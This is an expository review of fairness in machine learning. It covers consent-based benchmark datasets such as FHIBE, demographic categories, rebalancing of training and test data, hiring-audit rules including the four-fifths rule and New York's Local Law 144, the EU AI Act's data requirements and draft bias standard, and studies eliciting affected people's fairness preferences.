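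Parliamentarians are easy to photograph, but they did not agree to have their images used as test data. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tried to address this problem with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), built at Sony AI. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The subjects gave informed consent, were paid at least the local minimum wage, and can withdraw their images without repaying anything. They reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone. About 45 per cent of the images come from Africa and 4 per cent from Europe, so FHIBE is not meant to match the distribution of the world's population.

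Across eight kinds of task, such as detecting faces and outlining bodies, models tended to do best on people who were younger, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst on people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry. The pattern varied a good deal between models, however, and the detailed annotations sometimes pointed to a more specific cause than group membership:

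- Face detectors did better on people who use "she" than on those who use "he". For one detector, part of the reason was that bald heads were hard to detect.
- Face verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, was less accurate for people who use "she", because their hairstyles varied more between pictures.
- FHIBE and an older dataset gave opposite answers about whether models detect people with darker or lighter skin more accurately. For one model, the difference by skin tone in FHIBE disappeared in images where most of the body was visible.

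A developer who knew only that verification worked worse for women might collect more pictures of women. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the model robust to changes in hairstyle instead, which would avoid collecting more data from women.

Building FHIBE this way cost roughly $760,000, or about $74 per published image, not counting the time of 25 staff. Images cost about $308,500, and legal work, quality checks and a data platform cost roughly $450,000. Data vendors paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit somebody else's photographs. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. These were more likely to show older people, so removing them lost some of the diversity gained through the higher payments.

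### What the categories hide

No metric can reveal a disparity between groups that the dataset doesn't distinguish. Suppose a category called "Asian or Pacific Islander" contains 900 Asian people, for whom a model's error rate is 5 per cent, and 100 Pacific Islanders, for whom it is 30 per cent. The error rate for the whole category is 7.5 per cent. If the rate for white people is 7 per cent, comparing the two categories would miss the model's serious failure for Pacific Islanders. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making & Its Consequences* (2021) describes a risk of this kind in a common American technique that guesses people's race from their surname and postcode. The technique can return only six census categories, one of which combines Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders.

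The three companies' products classified gender only as "male" or "female", so Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two labels, which annotators assigned from names, titles and appearance. They acknowledged that this leaves out transgender identities. FHIBE collects self-reported pronouns instead, partly because people usually share these in public, while gender identity can be much more sensitive. This protects privacy but limits what a test can find. If a model often failed on transgender women who use "she", the pronoun data would not distinguish them from other women.

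Racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Bergman and colleagues note that the groups most fairness researchers use come from censuses and discrimination law, and can be unsuitable outside the United States, Canada and Europe. American racial categories don't capture caste in India, for example. FHIBE records ancestry by region of the world, which is more stable across borders but doesn't show how people in a particular country treat someone.

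Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type partly because those whom Americans classify as Black have a wide range of skin colours. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and assess the risk of skin cancer. Three of its six types can describe people seen as white, leaving rather coarse divisions for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker" because judging skin type from a photograph is imprecise. FHIBE still uses all six.

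Comparing error rates by gender and by skin type separately can miss differences between combinations of the two. For example, a model tested on four equally large groups might be wrong about 20 per cent of darker-skinned women, 20 per cent of lighter-skinned men and nobody else. Its error rate would then be 10 per cent for women, for men, for people with darker skin and for people with lighter skin. The Face++ results were less extreme, but the product was about equally accurate for darker- and lighter-skinned men, so nearly all of its skin-type gap came from women.

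Dividing people by several attributes at once can leave very few in each group. FHIBE's six pronoun categories, five age groups, 20 ancestry regions and six skin tones allow 3,600 combinations, of which 1,234 occur. Half of these have nine images or fewer, and the main subjects supplied about six images each, so a typical combination contains one or two people. Xiang and colleagues report much larger disparities when they divide people by both ancestry and skin tone than by either alone, but finer divisions tend to produce larger gaps between the best and worst groups by chance. When they identified the groups on which models performed best and worst, they sensibly kept only groups with at least ten people and tested whether the differences were significant.

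Very small groups can also reverse a conclusion about whether a remedy worked. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adjusted the cut-offs of models in eight evaluations to make selection rates more equal. The adjustment failed to help in five of the 14 cases with large initial disparities. All five results changed direction when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the cut-offs on separate data.

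The categories used for other facts, such as income, matter too. Organisations often replace exact incomes with bands before sharing data. In *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026) point out that banding can put most members of a poorer group into the lowest band. A lender then can't tell the better-off members of that group from the rest.

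### Whether to record people's groups

All of this requires curators to know who belongs to which group, and many datasets don't include that information. One argument for collecting it is that leaving it out may hide discrimination without preventing it, because a model trained without a race column can still infer much of that information from postcode, income and similar facts. Partnership on AI describes a familiar cycle in which a company releases a system, users expose its failures on social media, and the company makes hurried repairs. It also cites the early months of COVID-19 in the United States, when most state and local authorities left race out of their records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

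Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, set out the case against collecting demographic data. Someone who holds data on race, religion or sexuality can leak it, pass it to others or use it to discriminate. A company may also use the data for a purpose other than the one people gave it for. Whole communities are at risk too, because a fairness project can be used to justify more surveillance of people the state already watches closely, and can reduce a complicated identity to a fixed list of options. The company that collects the data usually also decides what counts as bias.

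How curators collect the data affects these risks. Andrus and Villeneuve compare three methods. Asking people directly gives them the most control and probably produces the most accurate answers, but many will decline. Paying annotators to judge from photographs or text fills the gaps but introduces more mistakes, and some attributes, such as sexuality, can't be judged from a face. Using software to guess is cheap and common, but the risks to both accuracy and privacy are high, since people may never learn that a company has classified them.

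A less accurate label is sometimes more relevant. If landlords turn away people who look foreign to them, a test for discrimination needs data on how applicants appear to landlords, so an annotator's guess may be more useful than the applicant's own description.

The objections seem stronger against adding sensitive columns to every customer database than against a small test set of people who agreed to take part. Such a test set can reveal many failures without exposing everyone the system judges. But it doesn't remove Partnership on AI's worry about pretrial risk scores, that collecting group data may draw attention to the bias in the scores and away from whether courts should use them at all.

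### How rebalancing works

Once a dataset records groups and labels, a curator can rebalance it so that every group has the same base rate, meaning the same share of positive labels. Collecting more records for a small group makes estimates of its rates more precise but needn't change its base rate. Narla credits Kamiran and Calders (2012) with proposing two ways to rebalance.

Resampling deletes or duplicates records. In the two-group example, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A are positive, compared with 200 of the 1,000 in group B. If the curator deletes 600 of group B's 800 negatives at random, 200 positives and 200 negatives remain, and both groups have a base rate of 50 per cent.

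Reweighting keeps every record but makes some count more than others. A common version works as follows:

1. Find the base rate for both groups together. Here, 700 of 2,000 people are positive, or 35 per cent.
2. Work out how many people of each kind there would be if both groups had that base rate, which is 350 positives and 650 negatives in each.
3. Divide these numbers by the actual ones to get the weights. Positives get a weight of 350/500 = 0.7 in group A and 350/200 = 1.75 in group B. Negatives get 650/500 = 1.3 and 650/800, or about 0.81.

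Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of positives and 20 per cent of negatives in both groups. The table shows how it performs on the original and reweighted data.

| | Group A, original | Group B, original | Both groups, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 32% | 41% |
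| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| False positive share | 10% | 16% | 13% |

On the reweighted data, the model satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal false positive share simultaneously. The theorems still hold, because these criteria conflict only when base rates differ, and the curator has made them equal in the data. But base rates in the real population still differ, so when an agency uses the model on real people, half of its flags in group B will still be wrong, compared with a fifth in group A.

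Rebalancing a test set changes some metrics but not others. The false positive and false negative rates stay the same because each is calculated among people with the same label, and everyone in a group with the same label has the same weight. Metrics calculated across both positive and negative labels change, including positive predictive value and the share of people flagged. An auditor who sees only the changed figures will get the wrong impression of how the model treats people in practice.

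If the curator rebalances the training data instead, the model itself changes. A model that can tell the groups apart will now give a score of about 45 per cent to someone in group A whose record implies a 60 per cent risk, and about 59 per cent to someone in group B whose record implies a 40 per cent risk, so the person with the lower risk gets the higher score.

### When equal callback rates concealed a gap

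Employers' past decisions are a natural target for rebalancing, since discrimination may explain why one group got fewer callbacks. Sariola, Button and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Fairness* with data from an audit study, in which researchers send out fictitious applications that differ systematically only in the attribute of interest. The original experimenters had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19 per cent of applicants aged about 30 but 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65, although the experimenters had given the age groups comparable skills and experience.

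Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network to predict callbacks. To equalise the callback rates in the training data, they deleted older applicants who hadn't received a callback. Each model recommended the top 16 per cent of applicants. The researchers compared false positive rates, meaning how often a model recommended applicants labelled "no callback".

Without rebalancing, the random forest's false positive rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants. After rebalancing, it was 3.1 points higher for older applicants, so the disparity seemed to have reversed.

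But the test labels still came from employers who discriminated, so a model that recommended a good older applicant could appear wrong. Sariola and colleagues therefore estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances, and changed test labels until the callback rates were equal. Measured against these labels, the rebalanced random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points and the neural network by 9.5 points, which is the disparity of about 10 per cent that the paper emphasises.

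Rebalancing corrected the overall callback rates but not the decisions about individuals. Every older applicant whom an employer had wrongly rejected was either still labeled a rejection in the training data or had been removed from it. When the researchers also changed the training labels, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points.

The results also depended on who was in the sample. The researchers selected records so that 90 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers rewarded. The rebalanced neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points when measured against the employers' labels, but favoured younger ones by 27 points when measured against the corrected labels.

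These results are good evidence that equal base rates don't guarantee equal treatment, but the exact figures are less certain. The corrected labels are estimates, and nobody can know which fictitious applicants deserved a callback. The model trained on corrected labels also had an advantage, because the researchers corrected the test labels in the same way. As published, their procedure gives callbacks to the rejected older applicants whom age had affected least, which is the opposite of its stated purpose and may be a misprint. The study tested only deletion, so reweighting might have done better or worse.

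### The world as it should be

A defender of rebalancing can accept that the data no longer match the population, because the mismatch is intentional. If employers have kept older people out of work, a model that learns from their decisions will help continue the exclusion. A curator who equalises the callback rates is stating how often employers ought to call each group. On this view, leaving the base rates alone is also a choice, since it treats the results of past discrimination as a suitable target for the future. Partnership on AI makes a related case for collecting group data, arguing that developers who lack it can't build systems explicitly meant to address historical discrimination.

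The reply is that the model will be used on people in the world as it is. Singh and colleagues say that an audit should normally cover the population the model will make predictions about. Suppose the two groups in the example are borrowers and a positive label means default. The reweighted model will then overstate the risk of people in group B and understate it in group A. Even if default rates become equal one day, lenders using the model now will turn away some borrowers in group B who would have repaid, and lend to some in group A who won't.

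The reply is decisive against rebalancing the test data without disclosing it, because a test should show what will happen when people use the model. It is less decisive against rebalancing the training data, as Amsterdam did for its welfare screening model. The question there is whether the resulting decisions are better for the people they affect, which may depend on what happens to the people the model flags. For example, higher scores in group B could bring more tutoring to a group that has had worse schools, or more tax inspections to honest people.

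Curators can make rebalancing easier to judge by keeping the original records, publishing the weights and testing the model on data with the real base rates. Users who share the curators' aim can then see its drawbacks, and those who don't can undo the weighting.

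## Who makes the choice: curators, companies, legislators and standards bodies

Curators who rebalance a dataset may act on their own view of how the world should be, but other people usually fund the work, sell the product or decide whether to publish the paper. In some places, officials have also set a metric by rule or begun writing rules for how companies must choose one.

### How much curators get to decide

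Zhao and colleagues held their 30 interviews between November 2023 and March 2024. The curators worked in universities and companies, and all had already built at least one dataset with fairness in mind. The interviewers asked them to define fairness instead of giving them a definition. Their answers covered three dimensions:

- Composition is about who and what appears in the data, and mostly means diverse representation.
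- Process is about how the work gets done, including fair pay for the people who supply and label the data, and credit for the curators.
- Release is about whether the dataset is transparent and open to others.

Only composition has much to do with the statistical criteria. A model can satisfy equalised odds whether or not its data labellers were paid decently. The dimensions also compete for money. On a fixed budget, a curator who pays people properly can afford fewer records, which makes the error rates of small groups less certain. Open release can conflict with the law. One curator had already begun work on a clinical dataset when they learned that French privacy law ruled out publishing it.

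Lack of money and data often determined what went into a dataset too. One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour and still struggled to recruit them. Another wanted to cover more languages but had training data only for Spanish and Arabic. A third thought the finest possible categories would be ideal but had to use coarser ones. Anyone who tests a model on these datasets will get no results for the missing groups, even though none of the curators had concluded that those groups didn't matter.

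Clients can be a bigger obstacle than budgets. One curator described clients who asked why they should care about the last 1 per cent if 99 per cent of their customers would be fine. Overall accuracy gives them little reason to care. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time for 99 per cent of customers and only half the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 94.6 per cent, less than half a percentage point below what it would be if the model worked equally well for everyone.

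Academic curators have to satisfy reviewers. Some deliberately kept annotators' disagreements, but reviewers may still ask for a measure of agreement and treat a low figure as a sign of poor data. Several curators complained that their field gives little credit for building datasets, which makes it tempting to reuse an old dataset and the metric people usually report on it.

One curator observed that most public datasets go unused, and that a very small group of elite institutions with close ties to industry produces most of the ones researchers do use. Other researchers then use these institutions' categories. Another curator pointed out that race works differently in a South Asian country than in America, but a researcher in such a country may have to use the American categories to compare results with published ones.

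The interviews covered only curators who were trying to build fair datasets, so they don't show how constraints affect people who weren't. Most of the curators came from North America and Europe. They also gave only their own side of arguments with clients and reviewers, and a client might have described the same argument differently.

### A rule about selection rates

American officials fixed a metric for hiring in 1978, in guidelines on how employers select staff. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain, the test for adverse impact has two parts. The first gives the four-fifths rule its name:

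impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group < 0.8

The second part of the test requires the difference to be statistically significant. Suppose an employer selects 10 per cent of one group and 7 per cent of another, a ratio of 0.7. This would count as adverse impact with 1,000 applicants in each group, but not with 100, because the difference could then easily be due to chance.

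The rule applies demographic parity with a tolerance. Because the tolerance is a ratio, it allows a smaller gap when the employer is more selective. Selection rates of 90 and 73 per cent pass despite being 17 points apart, while rates of 5 and 3.9 per cent, only 1.1 points apart, fail if there are enough applicants.

Like demographic parity, the impact ratio does not account for whether the people selected are qualified. If the earlier model that flags 20 per cent of each group were used to choose people to interview, its ratio would be a perfect 1, although qualified people in group A would be much less likely to get an interview than those in group B. A perfect predictor in the two-group example would have a ratio of 0.4 and fail.

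The law considers qualifications later. A low ratio can start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself make the employer's conduct illegal, because the employer can argue that the procedure serves a real business need and that no less discriminatory procedure would serve it as well. American employment law therefore uses demographic parity much as Fleisher would, as evidence of unfairness that further facts can rebut.

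New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 uses the same ratio. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. The law prescribes this metric but sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can fail the audit because of its ratios. The audit leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't measure how often the tool rejects good applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found the law had limited effect because employers have discretion in deciding whether it applies to them.

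### Balanced in total, unbalanced by position

The law's guidance lets a vendor pool data from many employers, and the official example calculation appears to merge all of it. Bommasani and colleagues tested what pooling can hide. They obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. The data covered 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

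For each position, pymetrics trained a model using the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants who were not recommended.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, the highest rate of any racial group. The researchers then applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, correcting for the large number of tests.

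| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

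Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that 26 per cent of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is higher. In the same article Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compares the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so the biases cancel out. That could happen, but in these data the large gaps were mostly in one direction, and only 0.5 per cent of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling probably hid the gaps mainly by mixing them with many positions where the groups did about equally well.

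The result is surprising because pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from each model before using it. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid adverse impact. The disparities may have arisen because applicants differed from the people whose data the company had used for testing.

The study can't show whether the models rejected good applicants, because the researchers had no independent measure of anyone's suitability. They could therefore test demographic parity but not equal opportunity. Only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, so the researchers may also have missed some adverse impact. The figures may not apply to tools that read CVs, because pymetrics' games are unusual.

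The audit rules don't address the label either. The models looked for people who played games the way an employer's current staff did. If those staff are there because of past discrimination, equal selection rates won't make them the right standard for new hires. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit can lend authority to a bad choice if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem and what alternatives those people considered.

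Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that no comparison of groups can detect. Suppose ten employers each reject 40 per cent of every group, so that all have perfect impact ratios. If their decisions are independent, about one person in 10,000 will be rejected by all ten, but if they all use the same model, 40 per cent will be. In the pymetrics data, 4 per cent of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, more than would be expected by chance. In an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms that had no common vendor, rejections were consistent with independent decisions.

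A vendor's choice of label and cut-off can affect a person's chances at many firms at once, giving the vendor power that no single employer has. The law assesses each employer separately, so nobody is accountable for the combined effect.

### The retreat from disparate impact

The four-fifths rule matters legally because American law can hold an employer responsible for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without intent to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Private applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's effect on employment discrimination policy still unclear.

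Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the hiring-software company Workday in 2023, claiming discrimination by race, age and disability after he missed out on more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening its clients would otherwise do themselves. Bana still thinks the companies that hire bear most of the legal risk.

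A rule made by officials can therefore lose much of its force without anyone showing that it was the wrong rule. This is one consequence of democratic control, and supporters of the order would say the system should work this way.

### What Article 10 requires

European legislators chose to regulate the data without naming a fairness metric. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the datasets that companies use to build and test high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit, education and welfare. Its central requirement is that datasets be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of their purpose (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

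artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* also covers many of the decisions that go into a dataset, including labelling, cleaning and the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Companies must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. If such a rule had applied to the health algorithm that predicted cost, its makers would have had to state their assumption that the cost of care measures the need for it, and somebody might have questioned it.

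The article doesn't specify whether "representative" data should match the population or cover each group equally well. It also doesn't specify whether bias means unequal selection rates, unequal error rates or something else.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

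The Act already let providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this was strictly necessary and they followed strict safeguards. The amendment also extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to the makers and users of other AI systems. An employer that buys a hiring tool can therefore use this data to look for bias the vendor missed.

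### A standard that leaves the metric open

The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. Companies don't have to follow these, but a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act, which gives companies a strong incentive to use them. According to the European Parliament, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

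The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It opened for public comment in October 2026, and the German standards body lists a draft dated November in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes the procedure it sets out:

1. The provider identifies groups at risk, starting with the categories in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
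2. For each risk, it chooses a metric and justifies the choice.
3. It fixes the size of the gap it will tolerate before running any tests.
4. It tests the data and the system's output. Testing the real-world outcomes is only recommended.
5. It records all this in a "bias profile", which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

The draft acknowledges that the metrics can't all be optimised at once, and it requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable.

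Fixing the tolerance before testing stops a provider from finding a gap of 12 points and then declaring that anything under 15 is fine. But it doesn't stop a provider from choosing a metric it expects to pass. In the two-group example, a provider that tolerates a gap of 5 points passes if it chose positive predictive value (80 per cent in both groups) and fails if it chose the false positive rate (20 and 5 per cent), and it could largely predict this without running the test. Calibration may be the easiest test to choose, since models often pass it without anyone trying to make them.

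How much this matters depends on how closely the authorities examine the justification. The draft's published scope is not entirely reassuring, since it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. The Charter's list of groups and discrimination law limit that freedom, but neither specifies which rates the provider should compare. A companion standard on risk similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*.

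Only the provider and the authorities will see the bias profile. Napolitano objects that people can't contest a choice they don't know about. Her example is Facebook's job adverts, which the campaign group Global Witness tested in several countries. In France, women made up 93 per cent of those who saw adverts for preschool teachers and 6 per cent of those who saw adverts for mechanics, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found discrimination in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are designed to show adverts to the people most interested in them.

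A company that believed this could write a sincere justification for a metric based on interest, and its system might pass. Authorities might reject the justification, but most high-risk systems in hiring, credit, education and welfare don't need an outside audit before use, because providers assess their own compliance. Providers can also declare that a system isn't high-risk.

### Who writes the standard

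The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that industry dominates the committee drafting the AI standards. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gives the group's figures: of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55 per cent in total. The figures show who drafts the standards but not who controls the result, because national standards bodies vote on the draft.

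The standards bodies agreed in October 2025 that key AI drafts could skip the final vote if the vote after public comment was positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the drafts. These changes save time but make it harder for latecomers, such as a charity with no budget for committee work, to change the text.

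In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained that the European Commission was doing too little to make the process open and accountable. The Commission had told the organisation that it was not responsible for the process or its outcomes, a position the European Ombudsman thought hard to reconcile with recent case law. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman called the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue.

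The European Ombudsman's final decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), came on 25 November. It found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But it encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency. The Commission's review may catch a badly written standard, but if a standard leaves the choice of metric to providers, the Commission has no such choice to review.

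### What gives someone the right to choose?

Each of these deciders has some claim to authority, but none has a good claim on every count.

| Decider | Expertise | Accountable to | Democratic mandate | Cost to them of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curators | The data, but often not their later uses | Employers, funders and reviewers | None | Some loss of reputation |
| Providers and their clients | The system and its purpose | Customers, regulators and courts | None | Lost sales, fines or lawsuits, if somebody notices |
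| Legislators and regulators | Law and policy, but little about any one system | Voters and courts | Direct or delegated | Occasionally an election |
| Standards committees | Testing methods | National standards bodies and, in the EU, the Commission | Delegated at most | Little, although members' employers may have to follow the standard |

A curator who knows that a label is unreliable for one group can rule out equalised odds on those data, and everyone else should probably defer to that judgement. But knowing how to measure a false positive rate doesn't give an engineer more authority than anyone else to decide whether honest taxpayers or the users of a flag should get priority.

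Legislators have a better claim to choose the metric, because the choice concerns how to share burdens among citizens. But in Europe they delegated it to the Commission, which handed it to the standards bodies, whose draft leaves it to providers. Whoever fills in the bias profile may make the final decision. In the United States, agencies, not Congress, created the four-fifths rule. An elected body may find it easier to decide about one system at a time, as a city council can, than to write a metric into a general law.

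The last column of the table is the most worrying because the people who bear most of the mistakes, such as rejected applicants and wrongly inspected taxpayers, aren't among the deciders. Ragnedda and Ruiu think affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. The AI Act only encourages their participation "where appropriate" when organisations assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Their exposure to mistakes is a good reason to hear from them before choosing a metric, though it doesn't make them right about which is best, and different victims of the same system may want different ones.

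### Should providers choose?

One argument for leaving the choice to providers is that the right metric depends on the use. Equal selection rates may suit job adverts but would make no sense for detecting breast cancer, and a committee that imposed one metric on every high-risk system would get many of them wrong. It would also be making a political decision it wasn't elected to make, so a standard that prescribes only a procedure may be the more modest option. Reporting a fixed metric can also become a formality, as New York's pooled ratios suggest, whereas a provider that has to justify its choice must at least think about it.

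The case against letting providers choose the metric is that they have a stake in which one is chosen. A metric that exposes a problem can delay a product, and the people it would have helped are rarely the provider's customers. Two providers of similar hiring tools could also choose different metrics, leaving an employer unable to compare the tools. *Standardised bias* doubts that relying on standards here is feasible or legitimate, and passing the decision on to companies makes the legitimacy problem worse.

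The argument from variety seems right, but it supports setting different rules for different uses, not letting each provider choose in private. Hiring is common enough, and people have studied it long enough, that legislators or regulators could require a few specific comparisons for every hiring tool, including selection rates for each position, and leave providers to justify any further metrics. For unusual systems, the provider may be the only one who knows enough to make a first proposal.

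If providers published their chosen metrics, the tolerances and their reasons for them, outsiders could challenge a provider before anyone was harmed. A statement that a tool allows a gap of 5 points in false positive rates reveals very little about how the tool works, so companies would have weak grounds for withholding it as a trade secret. A more serious objection is that some providers would surely write bland justifications to avoid lawsuits. A rejected applicant could still learn from a bland justification which comparison the company had made, and therefore which ones it had left out.

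## What happens when affected people are asked

The people affected by a system's mistakes could help choose its fairness metric. Researchers can ask for their views in four ways. They can show people pairs of models and work out which criterion fits their choices, explain several metrics and let people pick one, help people write their own criteria, or bring a group together to discuss the choice. Studies using different methods have reached quite different answers.

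### Working out a metric from comparisons

Few people can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes metric elicitation, which involves asking people only which of two models they prefer and calculating the weight of each type of error from their answers.

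In its simplest form, the method assumes that a person judges a model by a weighted sum:

score = w × true negatives + (1 − w) × true positives

Both counts are shares of everyone in the test, and w lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a low w cares mostly about catching positives. The best cut-off for a risk score is w itself. Metric elicitation uses Long's formula for the threshold in reverse, finding the cut-off a person likes best and working out from it how bad they think each mistake is.

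1. Start with the cut-offs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Show the person the results of each neighbouring pair of cut-offs, and ask which they prefer. This takes four comparisons.
3. Approval should rise to a peak and then fall, so the answers show roughly where the peak is. Keep the half of the range around it and divide that half into quarters.
4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.05, and take its midpoint as w.

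Metric elicitation has a person choose between pairs of models, then calculates from those choices how bad they consider each type of error. Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, are enough. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the method on real people, ten graduates in their twenties who compared models for diagnosing breast cancer. By the calculated weights, six of them treated a missed cancer as six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. For the other four, the figure was about 2 or about 31. When asked directly, none of the ten could give a figure with full confidence.

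The weights then matched 73 to 100 per cent of each person's choices in 15 further comparisons. If the comparisons were easy, many other weights might have matched as many, and Ali and colleagues had no baseline to rule this out.

*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) extended the method to fairness between groups, in three stages. In the first, a person compares models that treat every group identically, so the answers show only how they weigh different errors. In the second, one group gets the same prediction for everybody while the other group's error rates vary, which shows how much each gap between the groups matters to them. The third finds how many extra errors the person would accept to narrow the gaps.

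The method worked well in experiments, but these used randomly generated formulas in place of people. By the paper's own count of queries, even a yes-no prediction for two groups would take several hundred comparisons at the precision it used. The method also covers only gaps in error rates, so it would represent even the views of someone who believed in predictive parity as a set of weights on error rates.

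### Demographic parity in 2019, equalised odds in 2021

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tested which of four existing fairness criteria best matched people's judgments. They recruited 100 online workers to judge models that predict crime and another 100 to judge models that predict skin cancer. Each test showed ten imaginary people with their race, sex and actual outcomes, along with the predictions of two equally accurate models. The workers chose the model they thought was more discriminatory. After each answer, software updated the probability that the worker was following each criterion and selected the most informative next test, up to a total of 20 tests.

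Demographic parity fitted the responses of 80 per cent of workers in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario. No other criterion fitted more than 4 per cent. The researchers had expected error rates to matter most for crime and equal accuracy to matter most for medicine.

One possible reason is that people can see immediately whom a model flags but have to calculate its false negative rate for a group of three or four people. To check, Srivastava and colleagues showed another 20 people per scenario the gaps already calculated. They describe the finding as intact, but demographic parity fitted only 9 of the 20 people for cancer, compared with 17 of the 20 for crime.

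The workers were also willing to give up some equality for accuracy. In a separate survey, people chose between a model that was 94 per cent accurate overall but ten points less accurate for women, one that was 86 per cent accurate for both sexes, and one in between. They gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were high.

Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers about the kind of tool that helps hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of child abuse. The researchers explained three approaches to fairness, which were leaving an attribute such as race out of the model, demographic parity, and equalised odds. Participants slightly preferred equalised odds, but a slight preference among 12 people is weak evidence.

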